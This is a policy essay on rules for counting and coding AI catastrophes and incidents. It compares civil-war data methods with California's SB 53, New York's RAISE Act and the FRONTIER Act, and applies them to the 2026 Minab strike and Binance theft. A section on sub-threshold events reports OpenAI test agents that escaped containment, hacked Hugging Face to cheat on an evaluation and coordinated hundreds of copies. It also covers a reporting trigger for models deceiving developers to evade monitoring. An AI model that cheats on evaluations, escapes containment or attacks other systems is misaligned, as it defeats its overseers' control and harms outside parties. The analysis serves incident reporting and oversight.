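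Grouping harm by common cause avoids this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) does this for cybersecurity incidents at companies such as cloud providers and social networks. An incident is significant if it costs the company more than €500,000 or 5% of its yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Smaller incidents count together as one if they happen at least twice within six months, have "the same apparent root cause" and together exceed that loss. For a large company, three failures within six months that cost €200,000 each would qualify if one faulty update seemed to have caused them all.

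The word "apparent" is useful because the company does not have to finish its investigation before it reports. The rule also makes sense because, as the European Commission points out, repeated failures can reveal weak security even when each is small. But the rule covers only a company's own losses, so if 830 companies each suffered one breach, it would not add their losses together.

The main drawback of this approach is that someone has to decide how broadly to define a cause. Defining it as "the same model" would combine almost everything that goes wrong with a popular product, and defining it as "the same prompt" would separate attacks that obviously belong together. A drafter could choose something in between, such as the same safeguard failing in the same version of a model, though developers could still split some events on purpose.

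The table compares three event rules using California's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. It leaves out the other parts of the definition.

| Case | Single incident, read narrowly | Common cause | 12-month total for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terrorist uses a model's instructions to poison 20 people in each of six cities | No | Yes | Yes |
| An escaped agent causes $1.2 billion of damage over 18 months | Probably | Yes | No |
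| Unrelated gangs use several developers' models in 830 attacks that cost $2 million each | No | No, unless enough of the attacks share a cause | Only if one developer's share exceeds $1 billion |
| Sixty people die in unrelated accidents involving one developer's models in a year | No | No | Yes |

Common cause is the best of these rules for deciding what counts as a catastrophe, because it keeps the poisonings together without combining unrelated accidents. A 12-month total would work better as a warning. A developer whose total passed the threshold could be required to look for a common cause and publish what it found. For attacks that involve many developers' models, only a regulator or another outside body could add up the harm.

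Coders also often can't tell at the start how large an event will become. Sambanis suggests provisionally recording a war in a year with 100 to 500 deaths and keeping it only if the total passes 1,000 within three years. The keeper of an AI database could similarly open an entry after five linked deaths and label it a catastrophe if the total passed 50 within three years. The entry would have the right starting date, and researchers could compare the cases that grew with those that did not.

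The drawback is that nobody can be sure about the most recent entries until three years have passed. A database can mark them as provisional, but a regulator that needs a report within 15 days can't wait for the final total. It would have to require the report when the provisional entry opens.

The rule also requires reliable data on when people died. Sambanis found yearly deaths hard to establish for many wars, and for that reason he calls one of his own criteria very difficult to apply. He also marked 20 of his wars as ambiguous. AI developers keep dated logs of how people use their models, so they could sometimes date harm more reliably when it leaves a trace in those logs.

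## Coding ambiguous cases: causation, exclusions and uncertain counts

Even when coders know the date of every death, they must still decide whose deaths count, who caused them and how far to trust the total. Civil war researchers have tried several rules for making these decisions. The rules settle most cases, but others depend on a few dozen deaths that nobody can verify.

### Whose deaths count

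The Correlates of War project began with wars between states, so "battle deaths" originally meant the deaths of soldiers. Sambanis thinks a measure for civil wars should also count civilians, because armed groups in these wars attack civilians and use hunger and displacement to control them. He is tempted to include people who starved because of the wars in Ethiopia and Somalia, but he calls this a slippery slope, since it is unclear how far to trace a war's effects on health.

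It can also be hard to decide which deaths to count when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's computers. A death from a stopped ventilator is easier to classify than one from a cancer that went undiagnosed for two extra months. AI laws that count deaths don't specify how indirect the cause can be. Whoever applies them could set a limit in advance, such as counting only deaths within 30 days that a doctor attributes to the shutdown.

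Massacres just before or after a war are also hard to code. Sambanis suggests counting them as war deaths, which he considers the conservative choice. But most scholars treat the massacres of about 30,000 Ibos in Nigeria in 1966 as separate from the Biafran war, which started the following year.

### Losses on both sides

To distinguish wars from government massacres of unarmed people, many datasets require "effective resistance", which means that the stronger side must also lose people. Small and Singer, of the Correlates of War project, required the stronger side to suffer at least 5% as many casualties as the weaker side. Fearon and Laitin required at least 100 deaths on the government's side.

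These rules can give opposite answers. If rebels lose 10,000 people and the government loses 300, the conflict passes Fearon and Laitin's test but fails the 5% test. If rebels lose 1,000 and the government loses 60, it passes the 5% test but fails Fearon and Laitin's.

In Egypt, the choice of rule could decide whether the conflict of 1992 to 1997 counts as a civil war. Two Islamist groups, Gamaat Islamiya and Islamic Jihad, fought the state and attacked police, ministers, tourists and the Coptic Christian minority. They were organised and had a political programme, and around 1,200 people died, enough to meet a cumulative threshold of 1,000. According to Sambanis, whether a coder calls this terrorism or civil war depends on whether the state lost 100 people, which he considers a weak basis for classifying any conflict.

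Egypt's conflict would meet the 5% rule more easily. At most 1,200 rebels can have died, because that was the total death toll, so 60 government deaths would always be enough. If the government lost between 60 and 99 people, the conflict would count as a civil war under the 5% rule but not under the other, even if coders agreed on the facts.

Argentina in the 1970s is harder, because the two kinds of evidence come from different years. Sambanis compares four codings:

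| Source | How it codes Argentina |
|---|---|
| Singer and Small, 1994 | No civil war |
| Gleditsch and colleagues, 2002 | War in 1975, and possibly in 1976 and 1977 |
| Fearon and Laitin, 2003 | Civil war, 1973–77 |
| Harff, 2003 | Politicide (mass killing of political opponents), 1976–80 |

In Argentina, left-wing guerrillas fought the state in the early 1970s, and the military took power in a coup in 1976. The military attributed 492 deaths between 1969 and 1980, including those of civilian officials, to terrorist attacks. That suggests substantial resistance, but Sambanis doubts that total deaths from 1973 to 1977 reached 1,000, especially if deaths after the coup are excluded. From 1976 to 1983 the new government killed an estimated 9,000 to 30,000 people and lost few of its own. No period therefore had both enough deaths and enough resistance to count as a war.

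A coder who added up the whole period would get a different answer, which would depend on the estimate used. The 492 deaths are about 5.5% of 9,000 but 1.6% of 30,000. Including the guerrillas who died before the coup could push even the higher percentage below 5%. It makes more sense to record an insurgency, a coup and then a politicide, as Sambanis suggests a coder might, than to give the whole decade one label.

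Requiring resistance every year would not remove the problem. Sambanis imagines one group of insurgents that kills 60 soldiers or police in one year, none in the next, and five a year for eight more. Another group kills 20 a year for five years. Each group kills 100, and he sees no good reason to call only one conflict a civil war. In Cambodia, most datasets show no civil war in 1976–77, the years of the killing fields, although small battles took place near the Thai border. If researchers could show that the stronger side lost about 100 people between 1976 and 1978, many datasets would show a continuous war.

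### Recording doubt about a total

When a case is ambiguous, Sambanis prefers to include it, flag it and explain the decision in a separate document, so that other researchers can drop the cases they doubt. This works well for research because nobody has to make a final decision. A developer with a legal deadline has to decide whether to report, but it can still record which facts were uncertain when it made that decision.

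The Uppsala Conflict Data Program handles uncertain totals by publishing low, best and high estimates. Its best estimate uses the reports its coders consider most reliable. When they cannot choose between two reports, they normally take the lower figure. The high estimate can include deaths where it is unclear which groups were involved.

This caution guards against exaggeration, but it can make the best estimate too low, and news reports miss some deaths. Researchers can estimate the missing deaths by comparing separate lists of victims. Suppose one list has 100 names, another has 80, and 40 names appear on both. The first list includes half the people on the second, so it probably includes about half of all victims. That implies about 200 deaths, although the two lists together name only 140 people.

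*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip from Oct 7, 2023, to June 30, 2024* (Jamaluddine et al., 2025) used a more elaborate version of this method with three lists: hospital records, a health ministry survey and social media obituaries. It estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries, while the ministry had reported 37,877. Someone with many surviving relatives may be more likely to appear on every list, which would make the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low.

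In practice, uncertainty about a count matters for a harm threshold if it could change whether the threshold is met. If even the low estimate is above the threshold, coders don't need to settle the exact number. If the estimates for an AI incident are 35, 48 and 70 deaths and the threshold is 50, the entry should stay provisional. A regulator could look for a second list of deaths, such as hospital records, to compare with the developer's own reports.

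### How much a model must contribute

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk but does not define catastrophe. It covers actual events through its list of critical safety incidents, which includes harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". To code an event, coders must therefore judge whether the risk was foreseeable and material beforehand. A disaster that nobody could have foreseen might not count, regardless of its death toll.

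Under the law's attribution rule, a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, must "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must also come from an incident in which the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The State of California did not define "materially contribute", and neither does the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, which uses the same phrase. On a strict reading, a model contributes only if the harm would not have happened without it. On a looser reading, a model also contributes if it made the harm noticeably larger or more likely. Suppose a gang would have stolen $400 million from a bank's customers anyway, but a model helped it reach more accounts and take $1.2 billion. The robbery would have happened without the model,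 but the loss would not have passed $1 billion. This case clearly counts on the looser reading, and it might count on a strict reading if the test is applied to the size of the loss.

Coders could record the model's contribution to the harm separately from the final label. They might note whether the model was necessary for the harm, increased it, made no clear difference, or had an unknown effect. Anyone who reads the law differently could then recode the case without investigating it again.

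Incident databases can use much looser rules. *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) is an entry in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The Canadian company Coinkite had used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The tools missed a flaw, which thieves exploited to steal more than $100 million. The OECD classes this as an AI incident because the tools were part of the review.

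That is useful for someone studying how people come to rely on AI checks, but it would be a poor test for catastrophe, because almost any failure could qualify once companies use AI to check most of their work. Even if thieves had taken $10 billion, the case would fall outside California's definition, because missing a flaw is not one of the kinds of conduct it lists.

### What the exclusions remove

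The exclusions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act are nearly identical. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists three of them (public information, federal activity and share value) among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

**Publicly accessible information.** A model's output does not count if the same information is available "in a substantially similar form" from somewhere other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. A recipe that appears only in other chatbots' answers is not exempt. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers steps from 30 scientific papers into one clear procedure. Even though every fact was public, the procedure was arguably not available in a similar form, because a novice might never have found the papers or put the steps in order. An auditor could test a developer's claim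 that the information was already available by asking for a single source, published before the incident, that a novice could have followed.

The exclusion is also limited to information. A model that carries out a well-known attack by itself has done more than describe it, so it should not matter that the method is in a textbook.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity covers the U.S. government but not state police or foreign armies. Neither text specifies who decides whether an activity was lawful, or whether it remains lawful when it goes badly wrong.

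**Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model made no material contribution. This mostly repeats the main attribution rule, but it helps when a model is one component of a large system, because it makes clear that the model's presence alone is not enough for harm to count.

The exclusion for **lost share value** covers a fall in a company's share price, but stolen shares might still count as lost property, since the owner no longer has them. The exclusion doesn't mention cryptocurrency, so to exclude a fall in a token's price, a developer would have to argue that it resembles a fall in a share price.

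### Two events of 2026

Two events from 2026 show how these rules work together. In February, U.S. missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on a day when the military was using an AI targeting system. In October, thieves used an AI tool belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance during a theft of about $6.3 billion. Both events far exceed California's threshold but probably fall outside its definition.

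| Test in SB 53 | Minab school strike | Binance theft |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Met | Met |
| Single incident | Met | Met |
| Frontier model involved | Disputed | Unknown |
| Material contribution | Unknown | Unknown |
| Listed conduct | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Outside the exclusions | No, if the strike was lawful | Probably yes |

The result depends on the wording of California's definition. The threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no list of conduct and no exclusions. Under that threshold, the coding of both events would depend on whether a model materially contributed, which is the question with the least public evidence.

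### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds on 28 February 2026, the first day of the U.S. and Israeli war on Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, gives a range of 150 to 175 deaths, including at least 123 children. PressTV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) puts the total at 168. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in the figure, but its total falls within Erfan's range. A coder does not need to settle the exact toll, because even the low estimate is three times the threshold in California's SB 53, which does not require the victims to be in California.

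**The event.** Two missiles that hit one school in the same attack are a single incident on any sensible reading.

The military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Maven reportedly helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

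Amodei's statement is an admission of ignorance, so it is not evidence that Claude was uninvolved. Palantir's statement is about fault, but software can contribute to a strike while working as designed, for example by passing on an old entry that people then fail to check. A coder should also assess Claude separately from Maven, because SB 53 applies only to frontier models. If other software in Maven identified the target and Claude only summarised unrelated documents, Claude did not materially contribute.

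**The contribution.** The Pentagon probably has the best evidence but has not published it. Investigators began work in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

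Erfan, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the unreleased review found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The review apparently treats AI as one cause among several, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is too simple. "Over-reliance" also describes what people did as much as what the system did. To judge AI's contribution, a coder would need to know whether Maven recommended the school or only displayed a target that analysts had chosen years earlier.

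A Tomahawk with an ordinary warhead is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and nobody has reported that a model evaded control. The only remaining rule on conduct covers crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a person approved the target, as Amodei's statement implies, the strike probably does not qualify under that rule either.

The word "meaningful" makes the answer less certain. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. If one team had approved them all one after another, its oversight would have been close to a formality. But many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have reviewed some targets weeks before the war. The Pentagon could settle much of this uncertainty by publishing how long people spent reviewing the school and what they saw.

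Even if no human oversaw the strike, it would count only if the same act by a human would be one of the crimes the law lists, and only murder and assault could plausibly fit. Murder generally requires malice, which would be hard to show if officers mistakenly believed the building was a military target. Assault might be easier to argue, because launching a missile is a deliberate use of force, but the officers' mistake could still be a defence.

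The strike was an activity of the federal government, so if it was lawful, the definition excludes it whatever Claude did. A mistaken attack can be lawful under the laws of war if commanders took reasonable precautions. Outdated images and a shortage of staff to protect civilians are reasons to doubt that they did, but do not prove that the strike was illegal.

If the strike was lawful, this exclusion keeps the deaths outside the definition. If it was unlawful, the rule on human oversight is the main obstacle to counting them. The FRONTIER Act would lead to the same result because it has the same exclusion and similar wording on oversight. More evidence about Claude could matter a great deal to the public and to Anthropic, but it would probably not be enough on its own to bring the deaths within either definition.

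### The theft from Binance

Binance published a short statement on 30 October 2026, the day after the theft. Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to submit withdrawals, and did not mention AI. A fuller report followed on 3 November. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the company's account:

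- In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues.
- In September, someone posing as a project director approached another engineer who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
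- On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

A coder who closed the case after the October statement would have recorded a theft that didn't involve AI. That is a good reason to date each entry and reopen it when an investigation ends.

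The attackers took about $6.3 billion. Binance said around $2.85 billion of that had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, which leaves about $3.45 billion, still more than three times California's threshold. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) adds that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by 31 October.

A coder who counted only customers' remaining losses could get a total well below $1 billion. But Binance promised to cover the losses itself, so the cost moved from its customers to the company. SB 53 counts loss of property without specifying whose, and the exclusion for share value does not apply because the thieves took cryptocurrency.

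Withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The attackers took funds from several wallets but used the same access in one continuous theft. This should count as a single incident even under a narrow definition, although they spent five months preparing.

Constantin does not name the model behind the AI tool. If its developer trained it with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, it is not a frontier model, and the theft falls outside SB 53's main definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply the same definition to any foundation model, so they could still cover a smaller model.

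Constantin opens by saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of Binance's wallets. The timeline suggests that the tool contributed less directly, by helping them get into two developers' systems, and that they robbed the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

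Segal may be right, but an attack can depend on its only new element. If the engineer's computer already had access to the other two systems, the tool may only have saved time. If the tool had permissions that the engineer lacked, the theft might have been impossible without it. Binance could check its access records to find out which was true.

The case most clearly fails on conduct. People chose the targets, held fake interviews and ran the script, so the attack had plenty of human direction. They were criminals, but SB 53 does not require the oversight to be well intentioned.

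The text refers to a model "evading" control, and here people seem to have taken control of the model. That makes it difficult to argue that the tool evaded its user's control by serving the thieves instead of Binance's staff. A court would be more likely to accept this argument if the tool had ignored instructions or bypassed limits that Binance had set.

No exclusion clearly applies to the theft. The coding depends on the rule on human oversight. Public evidence on that rule is stronger here than in the Minab case, because Binance's own account describes people at work throughout.

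The result might be different under the FRONTIER Act if it were already law. Its wider rule on weapons covers non-public help with a cyber weapon, even if people direct the attack. Binance's tool was internal, so outsiders could not normally get its help. But the bill does not define "cyber weapon", and giving thieves a way into a colleague's computer is not obviously the same as helping to build or release one. The argument for applying the rule would be much stronger if the tool had written part of the malicious script.

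The bill would also make any "loss of control" of a frontier model a critical safety incident, whereas California requires a death or bodily injury. Binance would first have to identify the model behind the tool, but if it was a frontier model and a hijacking counts as loss of control, the theft could be a critical safety incident under the federal bill even if it was not a catastrophe.

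## Recording events that fall below the threshold

In July 2026, two AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. The attack apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

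The Minab strike and the Binance theft caused enough harm for California's definition of catastrophic risk but probably did not meet its requirements for the model's conduct. In the attack on Hugging Face, the models carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. The law lists both kinds of conduct, but the harm was far too small to qualify, so a database that recorded only catastrophes would omit the attack.

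### What smaller events can teach

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses and other small events should be much more common than catastrophes, so investigators can start looking for causes before a disaster happens. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives a more urgent reason to report them: governments need time to intervene before an incident escalates.

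The most useful thing to record about a near miss is often what stopped it. If a developer's own monitor shuts down an escaped model, that is some evidence the monitor works. In this case, KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI's safeguards had neither contained the models nor alerted the company in time, so the limited damage is little evidence that they work.

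Investigators should also record why an event grew. The models ran as many separate agents (copies working on tasks), which communicated through a message board. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Even if a weakness in the test environment let the first agents out, investigators would still need to record how hundreds came to work together.

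Investigators should study why AI incidents start separately from why they grow, because the causes may differ, as in the civil wars Lacina studied. Repairing the test environment could prevent many small escapes but do nothing to limit the next one that happens by another route.

Near-miss records can also put a rough upper limit on the danger. Suppose 30 escapes have all ended without a death, and each had the same independent chance of causing one. The 95% upper limit on that chance is roughly 3 divided by the number of escapes, or about 10%. After 300 escapes without a death, it would be about 1%.

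Thirty harmless escapes therefore give little reassurance. The calculation also assumes that the next escape will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the next model is better at hacking.

### Which events developers must report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act all use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report. Their reporting triggers are worded almost identically, but the federal bill omits a few words about injury, and the omission makes a large difference. The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law as enacted, with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives bill.

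| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, bill of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gets into, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Only if this results in death or bodily injury | As California | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Always | Always | Always |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | As California | Always |
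| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No injury needed, but other conditions apply | As California | As California |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or having enough facts for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after having enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

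The injury requirement leads to odd results. Suppose a model evades its developer's control and destroys $900 million of company records without hurting anyone. The loss-of-control trigger in California and New York would not apply, and the damage would be too small for the catastrophic risk trigger. If the model instead made a warehouse robot break a worker's finger, the developer would have to report it, because any bodily injury is enough.

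Quiroz-Gutierrez describes California's duty as covering loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages", which is broader than the law. Property damage counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than $1 billion in damage.

The deception trigger is the only one in the two state laws that can cover a true near miss. It has three conditions:

- The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.
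- It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The way it does so must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The second condition is sensible, because developers run tests that tempt models to deceive them and would otherwise have to report every test in which a model did so. The third is harder to apply, because a developer has to decide whether a small deception reveals a much larger danger. The developer will usually have more evidence than anyone who might check the decision.

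The reporting periods also start at different points. Suppose that on 1 March a developer has good reason to suspect an incident, but does not confirm it until 22 March. New York's 72 hours would run from the reasonable belief, so the report would be due on 4 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the law does not define. If it means confirming the incident, the report would be due on 6 April.

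Late reporting would be much more expensive under the federal bill, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation. A report ten days late could cost up to $10 million. In New York, all frontier developers must report, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones, with yearly revenue above $500 million.

### The attack on Hugging Face under these rules

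At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. If nobody was hurt, the loss-of-control trigger clearly did not require any developer to report the attack, however many agents took part.

Whether the deception trigger applies is harder to decide. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, which is a way of deceiving the people who set it. KQED's account also suggests that the exemption for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

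Still, cheating on a test differs from using deception to get around controls. If the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, they may have defeated the controls without deceiving anyone. OpenAI could settle part of this question by publishing what, if anything, the agents did to avoid notice.

New York's triggers would probably lead to the same result as California's, but they do not take effect until January 2027. The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because loss of control alone is enough. The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI had enough evidence to connect the attack to its models, not when Hugging Face noticed an intruder. A developer with poor monitoring would therefore have more time to report, although the victim would be in danger throughout.

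All three texts let members of the public, including victims, report incidents, but officials don't have to review a report unless it comes from a developer. Before it knew that an AI developer was responsible, Hugging Face would also have struggled to explain why the intrusion was a critical safety incident.

OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and then asked for a stronger law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

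Monitoring would help developers notice an escape sooner, but it would not by itself close the reporting gap. California's triggers already cover unreleased models, and the reporting form must include a question about whether an incident came from internal use. The attack stayed off the list mainly because of the injury requirement, so a company could detect the next escape within minutes and still have no duty to tell the state.

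OpenAI's wording is also narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network, or one that deleted another company's files without exposing any secrets. The federal bill's trigger, loss of control without an injury requirement, would be simpler.

An expert quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that OpenAI's proposal might hold back competitors because monitoring is expensive. This is a fair concern about monitoring, which OpenAI says needs a good deal of computing power. The objection is weaker against wider reporting triggers, since telling the state about an escape that staff have already found costs little.

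Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also thinks the law is too narrow. In Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, he argues that Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom has since revived parts of that bill, which he had vetoed, through a September order, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further steps on mandatory safety standards. Anyone applying the triggers in the table should check for amendments first. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

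### What California will publish

The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported. In August 2026, the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, explained how developers and the public could submit confidential reports, but did not state how many the office had received. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

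From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor. Johnson (2025) points out that the summary will be anonymous, so readers will not learn which models were involved. New York's first summary is due from January 2028, and the deadline in the federal bill is the same month.

Readers could easily misread a low number in California's first summary. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and that none of the breakouts triggered the law. The state could therefore report zero critical safety incidents even though at least three companies had disclosed breakouts.

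Those disclosures also show how disclosure dates can mislead. Anthropic and Meta may have known about earlier breakouts and kept quiet until OpenAI spoke, or they may have searched their records only after hearing about Hugging Face. Either way, a chart of breakouts by disclosure date would show a sudden cluster that may be unrelated to how often models escaped.

The reports will contain little to help researchers study causes. California requires the form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to cover what stopped the event, which safeguards failed or how much damage it did. Officials could add questions about these, and under the federal bill they could make the answers compulsory.

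Giving an incident a single date is also a problem, because someone looking for the cause could study the wrong period, as with the conflict in Eritrea. Constantin describes a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face. A good entry would date the first escape, the intrusion, its detection by Hugging Face, its discovery by OpenAI and the public announcement.

California and New York also don't require developers to correct their first reports, saying only that a developer "may" file an amended report if it learns more. Binance's account of its theft changed completely within four days, so optional amendments are a weak safeguard against bad data.

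The state might also learn of near misses from developers' risk assessments. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and an assessment could mention an escape that was not reportable as an incident. However, California lets each developer set a different reasonable schedule, whereas New York and the federal bill require an official's agreement.

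A future federal law could sharply reduce the number of reports California receives without any change in the number of incidents. The state may let developers comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule does not require them to report to California. New York avoids this problem by requiring developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Removing the injury requirement would be the most direct way to do that. It would also increase the number of trivial reports, such as a report of a test agent opening one forbidden web page, so the state would need a short form for minor events and a longer one for events that reached somebody else's systems.

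### Whether developers will volunteer near misses

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An event too small to report under SB 53 can therefore still lead to a lawsuit.

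Other developers may conclude that they should disclose less. That effect is probably limited when there is an outside victim, because the victim may publish the incident anyway, as Hugging Face could have done after it found the intrusion. The effect could be much stronger for escapes that only the developer knows about, which outsiders can count only if the developer discloses them.

Confidentiality only partly protects developers. California's attorney general can pass incident reports to other parts of government, and New York's reporting office must consider sending them to that state's attorney general. Legislators could encourage reporting by barring the state from using a prompt, honest report as evidence against the developer that filed it. The state could still sue over the underlying conduct if it found other evidence.

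### How public databases record smaller events

Public databases have broader entry rules than the laws, and the AI Incident Database sets no minimum level of harm. The OECD's 2024 definitions distinguish an AI incident, which leads directly or indirectly to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Under the same definitions, a serious AI incident involves a death or other serious harm, such as irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

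The OECD's grades depend on what actually happened, so they can understate the danger of a near miss. A broken finger counts as an incident, while a model that escaped and came within minutes of shutting down a power grid might count only as a hazard. A database could avoid this by giving each entry two grades, one for the actual harm and one for the worst harm that could reasonably have followed. The second grade is more speculative, so coders should explain it in a sentence.

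The people who run the databases also have to decide when several reports concern the same event. Editors of the AI Incident Database attach news reports about one event to a single numbered incident. If a similar event has the same causes, harms and AI system as a recorded incident, they can list it as a variant of that incident. The OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically.

Both methods can miscount. The count is too high if software fails to recognise that two articles describe the same hack, and too low if editors treat a hundred similar failures as variants of the first. The twelve entries on harmful chatbot conversations that Mengesha and colleagues studied show how large the undercount can be.

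The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. It can make the entries easier to analyse, but it cannot add events that the database missed. An analyst should not treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation or add their totals together.

The table shows how each set of rules would treat the attack on Hugging Face.

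| Law or database | Would it cover the attack? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state | Nobody died or suffered a bodily injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not, if it had been in force | Same rule on injury |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Loss of control is enough |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | It accepts harm to property and near harm |
| OECD monitor | Yes, probably as an incident | An AI system harmed another company's property |
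| MIT AI Incident Tracker | If the AI Incident Database includes it | It relies on that database's entries |

All three databases would treat the attack as one event, although 700 agents took part. This is right for counting containment failures, because the agents came from the same company's tests and worked together. The entry should still give the number of agents, since it is the best available measure of how far the event had grown.

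Press coverage affects these databases more than any of their written rules do. A database built from news reports could not record the attack until OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published their accounts of it. The 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found across three databases are therefore events that somebody noticed, connected to AI and made public.

Changes in coverage can even reverse the apparent trend. Suppose harmful events fall from 1,000 one year to 800 the next, while the share that journalists report rises from 5% to 10%. New database entries would rise from 50 to 80, an increase of 60%.

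Comparing news-based entries with confidential state reports would help estimate how many events the news-based databases miss, much as comparing lists of victims helps estimate uncounted war deaths. If few of the events reported to California also appeared in the AI Incident Database, the database would probably be missing many events. Researchers can't make this comparison from an anonymous summary, but state officials could make it and publish only the degree of overlap.

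### Checking whether coders agree

Database maintainers can test their rules by having two coders classify the same reports independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of reports on which the coders agree, but it is misleading when serious events are rare.

Suppose two coders read 200 reports and decide which describe serious incidents:

| | Second coder: serious | Second coder: not serious |
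|---|---|---|
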